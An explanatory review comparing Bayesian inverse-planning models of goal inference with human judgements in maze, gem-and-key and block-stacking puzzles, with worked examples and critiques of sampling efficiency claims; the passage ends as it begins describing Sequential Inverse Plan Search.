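# Comparing machine goal inference with human judgements in gridworld and block-stacking tasks

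## What is goal inference, and how is a machine's compared with a person's?

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve from its actions or situation. It is part of theory of mind, the capacity to explain and predict others' behaviour by attributing goals, beliefs and other mental states to them. Engineers want machines to infer goals well so that robots and software assistants can help people before they say what they want. Cognitive scientists use computer models of goal inference as precise hypotheses about how people do it, and test them by comparing the models' output with people's judgements. Much of this testing uses small puzzle worlds, where the experimenter controls everything the observer sees.

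A typical scene is a maze on a grid, seen from above, with a red, a yellow and a blue gem, some locked doors and a few keys. An agent picks up a key it wouldn't need for the red gem, so red now looks unlikely and yellow is the best guess. Then the agent goes back for another key, which makes most sense if it wants the blue gem, behind a second door. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, showed this scene to eight people in a pilot study and ran their own model on it. Every six time steps, they collected the people's guesses about which gem the agent wanted. The model's probabilities closely matched the average human ones, with a correlation of 0.99 (1 is a perfect straight-line relation and 0 is none).

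In most comparisons, a model and a group of participants get the same stimuli, usually short animations. The animation stops at chosen moments, called judgement points, and the participants report which goals seem likely. The researchers turn these reports into probabilities. In *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021), for example, participants selected the goal or goals they thought most likely. Selecting two goals gave each 50%, and answering "I don't know" gave every goal equal probability. The model also produces a probability for every goal at each judgement point. The researchers then average the participants' probabilities and score how closely they match the model's. A high score means that the model's answers are close to people's, but both could still be wrong about the agent's goal.

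### Inverse planning, step by step

Planning is choosing actions to reach a goal, such as the moves an agent should make to get a blue gem. Inverse planning starts with the observed moves and infers which goal would make them a sensible plan. It uses Bayes' rule to combine a prior and a likelihood.

The prior, P(goal), is the probability of each goal before the agent acts. Experimenters normally fix the list of possible goals in advance, and the model usually starts with all of them equally probable.

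The likelihood, P(actions | goal), is the probability that an agent with that goal would act as this one did. To calculate it, the modeller has to assume something about how agents behave. The standard assumption is that they tend to act efficiently but sometimes slip, and a formula called the softmax puts this into numbers. Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, whose main interest is in guessing goals from a single still picture, use it in this form for a step from state x to state x′:

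P(x → x′ | g) ∝ exp(β × [C(x → g) − C(x′ → g)])

C(x → g) is the cost of the lowest-cost path from x to the goal g, and the term in square brackets is the amount by which the step reduces that cost. Steps that bring the agent closer to the goal get large weights, and steps that take it further away get small ones. Dividing each weight by the total over all available steps turns the weights into probabilities.

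The temperature parameter β sets how reliably the agent chooses the best step. At β = 0 it picks at random among the available steps, and at high β it takes the best step almost every time. Chandra and colleagues call β a temperature, while Alanqary and colleagues call their equivalent an inverse temperature, which is more accurate because a higher temperature in physics means more disorder. A modelled agent that follows this rule is called a Boltzmann agent. It knows the best route from any position and errs only because of random noise in individual actions.

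Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of each goal after the evidence:

P(goal | actions) = P(actions | goal) × P(goal) / (the sum of the same product over all goals)

For several actions in a row, the likelihood is the product of the step probabilities.

An agent stands between gem A at the left end of a corridor and gem B at the right end, and can step only left or right. Each gem has a prior probability of 0.5 of being the goal, and β is 1. The agent steps right, which brings it one step closer to B and one step farther from A. If its goal is B, the step right has weight e¹ ≈ 2.72 and the step left has weight e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37, so the probability of stepping right is 2.72 / (2.72 + 0.37) = 0.88. If its goal is A, the weights swap and that probability is 0.12. The equal priors cancel, so the posterior for B is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88. After a second step right, it is 0.88²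 / (0.88² + 0.12²) = 0.98.

Changing the assumptions changes how fast the model becomes confident. With β at 0.25, the same two steps raise B only to 0.73, because a careless agent might well have gone that way by accident. The prior matters too. An observer who starts out 90% sure of A should put B at only 0.45 after one step right and 0.86 after two. A step right followed by a step left returns the model to its starting probabilities. This is a bit odd as a picture of human judgement, because a person who sees someone turn back may suspect they forgot something, a possibility the Boltzmann model leaves out.

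### The maze experiments

*Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2005) tested this approach in a simple world of animated sprites. *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) followed with two behavioural experiments. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) tested the approach more fully, and later work usually cites this paper.

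Participants watched a small circle, described to them as an intelligent alien, cross a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high toward one of three letters, A, B or C. The wall in its way was solid in some mazes and had a gap in others. In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's subject pool judged 99 such displays. At each judgement point they chose the most likely goal and rated the other two against it on a nine-point scale from "equally likely" to "extremely unlikely". The researchers rescaled each person's ratings to sum to 1 and then averaged them.

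Four models were compared on how well they predicted those averages. In M1, the agent has one fixed goal. In M2, the goal can change along the way, and in M3, the agent can pass through a subgoal first. H is a shortcut that uses only the agent's latest move and gives the most probability to whichever goal that move was towards.

Two more experiments changed the question. In the second, another 16 people saw the whole path and then rated which goal the alien had "had in mind" at an earlier, marked point. In the third, 23 people saw complete paths to a goal and rated which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place. The correlations with people's judgements were these:

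| What participants judged | One fixed goal (M1) | Changing goal (M2) | Subgoal (M3) | Last move only (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: the current goal | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Experiment 2: the goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Experiment 3: the route from a new start | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

M2 matches people's judgements best in the first two experiments, and M3 does in the third. (M2 and H could predict routes only with an extension.) Baker and colleagues conclude that people use different representations of a goal in different contexts. They also calculated how probable the displayed paths were under each model, without using people's ratings. In every experiment, the model that explained the paths best also matched people best. This is their best answer to the objection that one of several variants will usually fit. Participants therefore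 seem to have settled on the kind of goal that the alien's behaviour supported.

In the table, H scores 0.96 for the first experiment, within 0.01 of the best model, although it has no memory. All the models gave similar answers on most displays, and the difference between H and M2 came from a small group of trials. In those trials, the agent had walked around the wall although there was a gap in it. An agent heading for B would have gone through the gap, so people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both equally well. H rated the two about equally likely because it keeps no record of the detour.

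These trials are good evidence that people consider the agent's whole path and the routes it could have taken but didn't. But they also show that a model's overall correlation with human judgements may depend little on whether it does the same. In an open maze, an agent mostly moves towards its goal, so a crude rule based on direction matches people's answers very closely.

### Gems behind doors and words made of blocks

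In the gridworld puzzle Doors, Keys and Gems, the direction an agent moves is a less reliable sign of its goal. The agent wants one of three coloured gems, but locked doors may block the way. It has to fetch keys to open them, and each key works only once. An agent that wants a gem on the right may therefore have to start by walking left. It can also permanently lose its chance of reaching the gem by using a key on the wrong door. Although the grid is small, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the number of possible states at around 100,000, because the agent's position combines with every arrangement of keys, doors and gems.

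Chandra and colleagues use an 8×8 version in which the agent starts empty-handed and each door needs the correct key. In one picture, the agent is right next to a green key, and people infer that it wants the blue gem. They also use a plain 7×7 grid with three gems and no doors, where an agent standing near the blue gem is probably going to the blue gem. In the plain grid, an observer can infer the goal from closeness on the screen, but with doors and keys they have to work out what the key is for.

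Distance still matters in the puzzle with doors, because the agent walks towards the key it needs and eventually towards the gem. Researchers therefore pair the gridworld with Block Words, a task where distance doesn't matter. In Block Words, an agent spells a word by stacking lettered blocks into a tower, which the observer reads from top to bottom. The agent can pick up a block, put it on the table or stack it on another block, but it can't reach a block that has something on top of it. In Alanqary and colleagues' version, the observer knows in advance that the word is one of five, and the animation pauses after every two actions.

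In Block Words, nothing moves visibly closer to a goal such as the word "pear". The distance to a goal is the number of moves left, which depends on which blocks lie under which others. If a model's agreement with people in the gridworld came from some rule about direction, that agreement should fall sharply in Block Words, where the rule doesn't apply. If the same planning account fits human answers in both tasks, that is better evidence for the account than a fit in one. Block Words has its own shortcuts, such as comparing the letters stacked so far with the ends of the listed words, so a good score there doesn't prove that anyone is reasoning about plans. But it would be hard for one shortcut to work in both tasks.

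The block-stacking task came from automated planning, the branch of AI that studies programs for finding sequences of actions. In *Plan Recognition as Planning*, Ramírez and Geffner (2009) used an ordinary planning program to recognise an agent's goal without a handmade library of typical plans. For each candidate goal, the program checks whether some optimal plan contains the observed actions in the observed order. If none does, the program rejects that goal.

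Their own example shows how this works with words. Six blocks stand in a tower that reads S, T, A, R, E, Y from the top, and the agent's goal is to spell "year", "yeast" or "tray". In the three moves the observer sees, the agent lifts T off A, later lifts R off E, and later still picks T up from the table. The first two moves fit all three words, since the tower has to be taken apart to spell any of them. The third move fits only "tray", which needs T on top. "Year" has no T, and in "yeast" the T is at the bottom and can stay on the table.

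For their larger tests, Ramírez and Geffner made dictionaries of 20 English words spelled with only eight letters. Shared letters make early moves ambiguous, since many words may need the same block. After about one observed action, roughly 10 of the 20 words still had an optimal plan that matched the observations. After about three actions, the number was below 4, and after the whole plan, it averaged 1.2.

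This method filters goals and doesn't weigh them, so a single clumsy step can eliminate the true goal. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, repaired that in 2010. They illustrate the problem with an agent that wanders across an 11×11 grid to one of six goals, along a path that is optimal for none of them. The old method would have rejected all six. The new one runs the planner twice for each goal, once for the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions and once for the cheapest plan that doesn't. The difference between the two costs, Δ, sets the likelihood:

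P(observed | goal) / P(not observed | goal) = exp(−β × Δ)

After six steps of the wandering path, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C. The path is a less efficient way to reach A than to reach C, so C gets the higher posterior. The reasoning is the same as in the corridor, but with whole plans instead of single steps. This also takes less computation. As Ramírez and Geffner point out, the model of Baker and colleagues has to compute and store a value for every action in every state for every goal, while their own method needs only two calls to a planner per goal. The result is approximate, because the method counts only the best plan of each kind and ignores how many other good plans there are.

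Ramírez and Geffner did not use human observers in these tests. In 2010 they counted how often the hidden goal that had generated the actions came out among the most likely goals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues adapted the block task and cut the list to five words. Alanqary and colleagues then tested human participants on both Block Words and Doors, Keys and Gems.

### What "few samples" means

Exact inverse planning is easy in a corridor but very hard in these puzzles. The model has to compute path costs to every goal from a great many states, and if it allows for different plans, it must also sum over all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report that value iteration, the standard way to compute the value of every state, often failed to converge even after a million iterations on their larger puzzles. Researchers therefore use Monte Carlo methods, which estimate the full sum from randomly drawn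 paths or hypotheses, called samples. Some of these methods keep a set of weighted hypotheses about the agent's goal and plan, called particles, and update them as the agent acts.

This is what researchers are counting when they report human-like answers from few samples. Chandra and colleagues use ten simulated paths per goal. Alanqary and colleagues, who weren't trying to keep the number low, used 100 particles per goal and averaged over ten runs. A small number is interesting because a person glancing at a puzzle presumably can't consider thousands of possible plans.

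In machine learning, "few samples" more often refers to training examples, and "few-shot" describes a system that learns a task from a handful of them. Inverse planning models have built-in knowledge of the rules of the puzzle, the cost of each action and normally the list of goals, rather than learning from a store of labelled behaviour. They still use some human data. Alanqary and colleagues chose each model's settings, including the noise levels, by searching for the values that gave the highest correlation with their participants' average judgements. They then checked that their main result held over a range of settings.

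Statisticians also call a group of participants a sample, and in this literature those groups are often small. Alanqary and colleagues recruited 20 people for the gem task and 32 for the word task, and kept 18 and 27 for the analysis. The number of participants affects how precisely a study can measure the average human answer, but not how many paths a model has to simulate to match it.

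## How can ten samples from one snapshot give answers like people's?

The ten simulated paths per goal are used in a harder version of the problem, in which the observer sees no actions. Chandra and colleagues begin with the example of comic books, whose readers can often tell from a single panel where the characters came from, what they want and what will happen next. In the puzzle version, the observer gets a snapshot, a single picture of the agent's current state, and has to work out which gem the agent is after. The observer may not know where the agent started.

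A snapshot contains no steps for inverse planning to score, so for each goal the model simulates paths the agent might have taken to its present position and onward from there. It gives the highest probability to the goals whose paths would most often produce that snapshot.

### How likely is this picture?

Bayes' rule works as before, with the picture x in place of the actions. The agent could have started in many places and taken many paths, and the likelihood adds them all up:

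P(x | g) = Σₛ P(s) × Σ_π P(π | s, g) × P(x | π)

Here s is a starting state and π is a path from s to the goal g. P(s) is the probability assigned to s before anyone sees the picture. P(π | s, g) is the probability that an agent going from s to g takes path π. The model computes this by multiplying the softmax probabilities of the steps, so direct paths count for much more than wandering ones.

P(x | π) is the probability that a snapshot of an agent following path π shows x. It is zero if the path never passes through x. Otherwise, Chandra and colleagues set it to 1 divided by the path's length, assuming that the snapshot is equally likely to come from any point on the path. This is an example of the size principle, which cognitive scientists first used to model how people learn concepts. Under this principle, a hypothesis that allows few observations gives each of them a higher probability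 than a hypothesis that allows many.

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered from the left. An agent starts in cell 1 and walks straight to a gem, which is in either cell 3 or cell 5. The picture shows the agent in cell 2. The path to cell 3 covers three cells and the path to cell 5 covers five, so the likelihoods of this picture are 1/3 and 1/5. With equal priors, the posterior for cell 3 is (1/3) / (1/3 + 1/5) = 0.625.

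The nearer gem is rated more likely only because of the lengths of the paths. A model that scored only the agent's step from cell 1 to cell 2 would leave the gems at 50% each, because that step brings the agent one cell closer to both.

If the starting cell is uncertain, the model averages over the possible starting cells. Suppose the agent is equally likely to have started in cell 1 or in cell 2 itself. From cell 2, the two paths have lengths 2 and 4. The likelihood for the nearer gem becomes the average of 1/3 and 1/2, about 0.42, and for the farther gem the average of 1/5 and 1/4, about 0.23. The posterior for cell 3 rises slightly, to 0.65.

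Dividing by length makes sense if someone takes exactly one picture per journey, but less sense if they look into the corridor at a random moment. A random look is more likely to catch a long journey than a short one, in this case by 5 to 3, which exactly cancels the nearer gem's advantage. Chandra and colleagues take the size principle from earlier work and don't compare their model with a version that lacks it, so their human data can't show how much of the agreement depends on it.

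### Goals from cookie crumbs

Their model builds on one for scenes that the agent has already left. *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2020) proposed that people interpret such scenes by reconstructing what the agent did. *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction* (Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger, 2022) gives a fuller account. Its scenes show a room of 7×7 squares from above, with a possible goal in each of three corners, up to three doors and sometimes walls. A small pile of cookie crumbs lies on the floor, and the agent could have dropped it at any point on its path. Each journey leaves one pile, so dividing by the length of the path is exactly right here.

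Forty people looked at 23 of these rooms and used sliders to rate how likely each goal and each door was. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.94 with the average ratings (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 0.96). Lopez-Brau and colleagues had fixed the model's settings and registered its predictions before they collected any data, so the result is more convincing than a similar correlation from a model whose settings were chosen to fit the participants' ratings.

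Lopez-Brau and colleagues also tested whether people might be using simple distances. A statistical model given the distance from the crumbs to each goal, the average distance to the doors and the number of doors reached a correlation of only 0.49. A crude rule had done far better in Baker and colleagues' mazes, but Lopez-Brau and colleagues had designed their rooms to defeat such rules. For instance, the goal nearest the crumbs wasn't always the right one. A better-designed shortcut might have come closer to people's judgements, because they fitted the distance model to only 22 rooms at a time, and only to the goal people rated highest in each.

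The strongest evidence for reconstruction comes from an experiment in which 40 people drew the path they thought the agent had taken, one per room. The share of paths that ended at each goal, or began at each door, correlated at 0.89 with the confidence other people had stated on sliders in the first experiment. This doesn't establish that each person had the whole spread of paths in mind, because people who each drew only their favourite path could produce the same spread if their favourites differed.

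The model also matched people's judgements closely (correlation 0.91) when 160 people saw a record of the agent's nine previous visits, which changes the prior. The match was weaker (correlation 0.76) when people saw two piles of crumbs and judged whether one or two agents had been in the room. The interval for that second correlation is wide, from 0.43 to 0.91, because there were only 15 rooms.

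### Why most simulated journeys are wasted

Lopez-Brau and colleagues calculated their model's answers with a method that Chandra and colleagues describe as rejection sampling. The program picks a starting place and simulates an agent walking from there to a goal. If the path crosses the observed square, it scores 1 divided by its length; otherwise it scores zero. The average score over all simulated paths is the estimated likelihood of the picture given that goal.

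Rejection sampling gives the right answer with enough samples, but it simulates the agent's path without using the picture, so the path usually misses the observed cell. Suppose one path in 50 passes through that cell. The chance that ten samples all miss is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. With three goals and ten samples for each, 55% of runs produce no useful path for any goal. In another 37%, exactly one goal gets a useful path, and the program then gives that goal a probability of 100%, which is usually far too high.

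The problem gets much worse in richer puzzles. A 7×7 room has at most 49 places where the agent can be, but six blocks with different letters can stand on a table in 4,051 arrangements, and a simulated builder has to produce exactly the one in the picture. In the block scenes that Chandra and colleagues print, ten samples never produced a match, and in some scenes 1,000 didn't either.

Lopez-Brau and colleagues simulated 1,000 combinations of door and goal, with 1,000 paths for each combination. That makes a million paths, or about 333,000 for each of the three goals. Chandra and colleagues compare the 333,000 with their own ten samples and report that their method is up to 30,000 times more efficient. But Lopez-Brau and colleagues chose the larger number themselves, and they give no sign of having looked for the smallest one that would work. Extra paths add little computing time when the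 room is small.

### Tracing the journey backwards

The first improvement is to simulate only journeys that pass through the observed state, x. Each such journey has a past, from the start to x, and a future, from x to the goal. The program can sample the two parts separately and join them at x. The future is easy to sample, since the program puts the simulated agent at x and lets it walk to the goal. Only the length of this part matters in the formula, because it affects how probable it is that the snapshot shows this particular moment.

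The past is harder because an agent simulated from some start towards the goal will rarely pass through x, which is the original problem again. The number of possible starts can also be enormous. If someone sees a driver on the way to work, the driver's home could be anywhere in the city.

Chandra and colleagues found the solution in computer graphics. To draw a realistic three-dimensional scene, a program has to add up the light that reaches each pixel along all possible paths, including those that bounce off several surfaces. Programs that use path tracing follow rays backwards from the camera until they reach a lamp, because nearly all rays followed outward from the lamps would miss the camera. In the goal problem, the observed state corresponds to the pixel, each action to a bounce, and the agent's unknown starting place to the lamp. Graphics researchers have spent decades reducing the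 computation needed for this kind of sum, and Chandra and colleagues borrow three of their techniques.

The program uses importance sampling to choose plausible steps backward in time. At each step, it chooses a state the agent could have come from. Choosing uniformly at random would produce many implausible paths, so the program is more likely to choose states from which an agent with this goal would probably have moved to the current one. It corrects for this bias by weighting each choice by the probability that the agent would make the move, divided by the probability that the program would choose it.

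Suppose the gem is at the right end of a long corridor and β is 1, so the agent steps right with probability 0.88 and left with probability 0.12. It may have entered the observed cell from the left-hand neighbour by stepping right, or from the right-hand neighbour by stepping left. If the program picks each neighbour with probability 0.5, the weights are 0.88 / 0.5 = 1.76 for the left-hand neighbour and 0.12 / 0.5 = 0.24 for the right-hand one. If it picks the left-hand neighbour 82% of the time, the weights are about 1.07 and 0.67. The average weight is 1 either way, so both schemes are right in the long run. But the weights vary less in the second scheme, so it needs fewer samples to give a steady estimate.

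The program also needs a rule for when to stop, because the agent could have been wandering for any length of time. With Russian roulette, it stops at each step with a fixed probability, say 1 in 10, and takes the state where it stopped as the start of the journey. Stopping alone would undercount long journeys, so the program divides the path's weight by 0.9 each time the path continues and by 0.1 when it stops. A few finite paths can then represent an unlimited number of longer ones without biasing the estimate.

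A backward path can still be useless if it ends where the agent couldn't have started. If the agent must have come in through one of two doors, that rules out most squares. Chandra and colleagues give the example of someone who started somewhere on the 35th floor of a large building. Backward paths may never reach the 35th floor, and forward paths from there may never reach the observed state. Bidirectional path tracing addresses this by simulating some paths forwards from plausible starts and storing the states they visit. When a backward path reaches a stored state, the program joins the two paths into a complete past. This step is optional, and when a model uses it, the forward paths are extra simulations that a count of backward samples doesn't include.

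The last improvement concerns planning. All these steps use the probability that an agent with a given goal would make a given move. Chandra and colleagues find it implausible that people work out the value of every action in advance, as earlier models do, because people judge new situations quickly. Adding a large area that the agent can't reach also shouldn't make the puzzle harder. Their program uses A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising routes first, and computes distances only when it needs them. It searches backwards from the goal so that it can reuse most of the distances it has already found. The method works for puzzles like these, where the agent is trying to reach a goal state and the planner can compute the distance to it.

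Each sample is a whole imagined journey, past and future, and takes a lot of calculation to produce. For each step into the past, the program has to compare the possible previous states, using distances from the planner. It samples ten journeys per goal, so with three gems it samples 30.

### How close do ten samples get?

To check the method, Chandra and colleagues compared it with rejection sampling on a 4×4 grid, using 25,000 samples for each. The two methods gave indistinguishable likelihoods in every cell. This is good evidence that the shortcuts don't distort the answer when many samples are used, at least in a simple grid, but it doesn't show that ten samples are enough.

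The researchers compared the posterior from ten samples with the posterior from 1,000 using total variation distance, which is half the summed absolute difference between two probability distributions. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. They averaged the distance over all the test scenes and 100 repetitions. As a second reference, they used rejection sampling with 10,000 samples.

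| Puzzle | Ten rejection samples, against 1,000 of the new method | Ten samples of the new method, against 1,000 of the same | Ten samples of the new method, against 10,000 rejection samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid, two doors | 0.063 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Plain grid, start anywhere | 0.159 | 0.054 | 0.084 |
| Keys, agent holding no key | 0.409 | 0.108 | 0.410 |
| Keys, agent holding the pink key | 0.388 | 0.157 | 0.382 |
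| Keys, agent holding the green key | 0.381 | 0.119 | 0.312 |
| Blocks | 0.985 | 0.358 | no stable reference |

These are the published figures. In an earlier version of the paper, the distances from the 1,000-sample reference in the three keys rows are twice as large, apparently because of a missing factor of one half that the researchers later added.

Chandra and colleagues call the ten-sample answers "near-convergent", meaning that more samples would hardly change them. This is fair for the plain grids, where distances of 0.026 and 0.054 mean that about 3 and 5 percentage points of probability are on the wrong gem. In the keys puzzle, 11 to 16 points are misplaced. A gem that should get 70% might get 55%, which is a visible error but would usually leave it as the favourite. The description is wrong for the blocks puzzle, where 36 points are misplaced. A word that should get 80% could end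 up with 44%, and another word could overtake it. These figures are averages, so some individual runs are further off.

In the keys puzzle, the two estimates of the true posterior appear to disagree. In scenes where the agent holds no key, the ten-sample answers are 0.11 from one estimate and 0.41 from the other, so the two estimates must be at least 0.30 apart if both averages cover the same scenes. The gap is at least 0.22 for the pink key and 0.19 for the green. Both methods are estimating the same quantity, so at least one of them hadn't converged. It was probably rejection sampling, because even 10,000 samples may leave only a few useful paths in a puzzle with several stages. In that case, the only evidence that the new method has converged in the keys puzzle is its agreement with a longer run of itself.

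Judging by the table, the new method's advantage in the small two-door grid is probably closer to a factor of ten than to 30,000. Lopez-Brau and colleagues used 333,000 samples per goal for this kind of room, but ten rejection samples already came within 0.063 of the reference. Ten samples from the new method came about two and a half times closer. Because Monte Carlo errors typically shrink with the square root of the number of samples, about 60 rejection samples might have done as well. This estimate is rough, partly because the researchers don't explain how they scored runs in which every sample missed. In the blocks puzzle, the new method gave some answer where rejection sampling gave none.

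### The comparison with people

Chandra and colleagues recruited 200 participants for each of three experiments through Prolific, an online recruitment service for research. Participants read instructions, watched a sample video of an agent in the puzzle and had to answer comprehension questions correctly before continuing. The researchers excluded no one's answers. Judging by the pay, they expected the plain grid and the blocks to take about five minutes each and the keys about eight, so these were fairly quick judgements.

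In the plain grid, participants saw the agent on one square and judged which of the three gems it wanted, given that it could have started anywhere. For the version with two doors, the researchers used the results of Lopez-Brau and colleagues instead of running a new experiment. In the keys puzzle, participants again judged which gem the agent wanted, from a picture that showed it holding no key, the pink key or the green key. The researchers left out some squares where a sensible agent would have no reason to be.

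In one picture from the keys puzzle, the agent already holds the pink key and stands directly above the green one. It might be about to collect the green key too, in which case its goal would be unclear. People judged that it still wanted the red gem, and the model gave the same answer. A rule that always takes the nearest object as the agent's next target would probably have been wrong here.

In the blocks puzzle, someone is spelling a word with six lettered blocks when a fire alarm goes off, and they leave before finishing. An observer who sees the blocks can try to infer which word the person was spelling and which blocks they had touched. Chandra and colleagues present human results only for the second question, comparing the model's probability that the person touched each block with participants' judgements. This comparison tests reasoning about the past, and only indirectly reasoning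 about the goal.

Chandra and colleagues present a scatter plot comparing the model with people for each puzzle, and describe the correlations as strong. In the text and caption, they give no coefficient to compare with the 0.94 from the crumbs experiment, and they don't state whether the model's values in these plots come from ten samples or 1,000. They mention the good correlations and the small number of samples in the same sentence of the published abstract, which suggests ten but doesn't confirm it.

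If the plots use 1,000 samples, the case that ten samples give answers like people's depends on two findings, that the 1,000-sample answers resemble people's and that the ten-sample answers resemble the 1,000-sample ones. In the plain grid, both seem to hold, so ten samples should match people nearly as well as 1,000 do. In the keys puzzle, the second finding is weaker. In the blocks puzzle, the two findings concern different things, because the measure of convergence is about the word and the human comparison is about the touched blocks.

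Chandra and colleagues also show ten-sample answers directly, as coloured maps of the grid and coloured blocks, next to the 1,000-sample answers and the human ones. They say the patterns look alike. A reader can check this by eye, but errors of 10 or 15 percentage points are easy to miss on a coloured map. Each human value is also an average over many people, while one run of ten samples is a single noisy estimate. Averaging many runs would smooth the model's answers too, but it would take far more than ten samples in total.

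Unlike Lopez-Brau and colleagues, Chandra and colleagues report no comparison with a simple rule based on distance. Such a rule might do well in the plain grid, so the keys puzzle is better evidence that people and the model share more than a preference for whatever is close.

### Three demonstrations without participants

Chandra and colleagues also applied the method to three problems for which they collected no human judgements. They chose cases where the right inference seemed fairly obvious and checked that the model made it.

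The first comes from a 2017 study by Baker and others in which people watched a student look for lunch. Two food trucks are parked on opposite sides of a wall, and the student can't see the far one from home. In the snapshot, the student is beside the wall, heading back towards the near truck, which is Korean. The far truck is Lebanese. The model infers that the student has already looked behind the wall and was hoping for Mexican food, which neither truck sells. If the student is heading the other way, the model favours the explanation that the student dislikes Korean food and doesn't yet know what the other truck sells. In the 2017 study, people who saw the student's whole walk made inferences that matched a model's. No one has tested whether people would agree with this model about a single snapshot.

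In the second, a guard chases a thief through a museum with four doors, only one of which is an exit. The model has to infer which one is the thief and which door the thief is heading for. When the two stand in symmetrical positions, the model assigns a high probability to one door being the exit but leaves the roles uncertain, as the researchers thought it should.

The third is the cart-pole problem, a standard exercise in control engineering in which a cart moves left and right to keep a pole upright. From a still picture, the model estimates how fast the cart and the pole are moving. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so the chance that a randomly simulated path passes through exactly the observed state is zero, and rejection sampling can't work. The new method works with the help of a neural network that Chandra and colleagues trained to run the physics backwards. When the pole has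 almost fallen over, the model infers that it is falling fast and that the cart is moving quickly to get back underneath it.

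## Do models still match people when the observed agent makes mistakes?

The ten-sample model treats the observed agent as a Boltzmann agent, which may take a wrong step but always knows the best route from where it stands. People also make mistakes by acting before they have thought far enough ahead. For example, someone may lock themselves out of the house because their plan didn't include taking the keys, even though they closed the door exactly as they meant to.

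Alanqary and colleagues built some of their animations around agents' mistakes. In one, the red gem is behind two doors. The agent uses the key it is carrying on the first door, when it should have gone to collect two other keys, and can't open the second door when it gets there. As soon as the first door opened, participants recognised that the agent wanted the red gem, although they knew the agent would never reach it. At the same moment, the Boltzmann model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem the agent could still reach without a key.

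### Why a wasted key misleads a Boltzmann model

The softmax formula compares the distance to the goal before and after a step. Once the agent has wasted its key, no path leads to the red gem, so the distance is infinite and the step gets zero weight. The model therefore assumes that an agent that wanted red would never take this step, however careless it was about ordinary ones. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of red then drops to zero and stays there, at the same point where people become sure that the agent wanted red.

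This effect can be weaker in working programs. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their own model with Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, a method that works out which rewards would explain an agent's behaviour. Their version of the method assumes a Boltzmann agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(5 × value). Reaching the gem is worth 1, and each step of delay reduces that value by 10%, so a gem ten steps away is worth 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35. A gem behind a door that can never open is worth 0. If one step keeps the gem ten steps away and another locks it out forever, the two steps have weights of 5.7 and 1, so the agent takes the second 15% of the time. Seeing that mistake therefore makes the true goal less probable but does not rule it out.

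After the mistake, every action is worth 0 to an agent whose goal is the red gem, so in this model all its actions are equally likely. People see the walk to the second door as a strong clue that the agent wants the red gem, but in the model it is no stronger evidence for that goal than a walk in any other direction.

The discount also creates a bias towards nearby gems. Suppose a step right brings the agent closer to two gems, one 4 steps away and one 16 steps away, and its only other option is a step left. With the same settings, an agent that wants the near gem steps right 67% of the time, and an agent that wants the far one does so only 55% of the time. The step therefore counts as evidence for the near gem, although it is equally sensible whichever gem the agent wants. In one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' examples, the agent wants the blue gem and fails to reach it. The baseline rates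 red most likely both before and after the failure, partly because of this bias.

They also tried a version of Ramírez and Geffner's method, which compares the cost of the agent's plan with that of the best one and assumes that the agent can still reach every goal. In the same example, the method had ruled out the red gem before the agent wasted its key, but afterwards it again rated all three gems equally likely.

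Backtracking causes a milder problem. When an agent turns back for a key it forgot, people quickly change their minds about its goal, but under a Boltzmann model the return journey can be due to random slips, so the model's goal probabilities change slowly.

### A planner that stops early

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues model mistakes as errors in planning rather than in action. Their boundedly rational planner searches a limited way ahead, follows the plan it finds, and then plans again.

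For each round of planning, the model randomly draws a search budget from a negative binomial distribution. The budget is the maximum number of states the agent can examine in that round. With the settings used in most of the tests, the agent stops as if it had a 5% chance of losing patience at each state and gave up the second time this happened. The average budget is 38 states. About 3% of budgets are below 5, and about 4% are 100 or more.

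The agent spends its budget on a noisy version of A*. Ordinary A* gives each state s a score, f(s) = c(s) + h(s), where c is the cost of getting there and h is a quick estimate of the distance left to the goal. It always examines the state with the lowest score next. The noisy version chooses at random, with

P(examine s next) ∝ exp(−f(s) / γ)

so that promising states are more likely but not certain. If the budget runs out before the search reaches the goal, the path to the last state chosen becomes a partial plan. The agent carries out this plan exactly. It plans again only when it gets to the end or finds itself somewhere the plan didn't anticipate.

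Such an agent can waste a key when its search stops too early. Suppose it has one key and is next to a door. The gem is 6 squares away, behind that door and a second one, and the spare keys are 5 squares away in the opposite direction. The estimate h ignores doors, so each step through the first door towards the gem adds 1 to c and takes 1 off h, and the score stays at about 6. Each step towards the spare keys adds 1 to both, which raises the score to 16 by the time the search reaches them. The search therefore examines the squares beyond the first door first. With a large budget, it exhausts those squares, finds no way through the second door and turns to the spare keys, but with a small budget, it stops while the route through the first door still has the lowest score, and the agent unlocks that door.

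The random choice of states probably matters less than the budget. At γ = 0.1, the usual setting, a state whose score is 1 above the best gets about 1/22,000 of the best state's weight. If every action costs 1, the randomness mostly just breaks ties. Most of the mistakes must then come from stopping early and from what h leaves out.

### Sequential Inverse Plan Search

An observer who allows for unfinished plans has to infer the plan as well as the goal, and there are far too many combinations of the two to consider them all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), instead tracks a set of particles, each a guess about the agent's goal and its plan so far.

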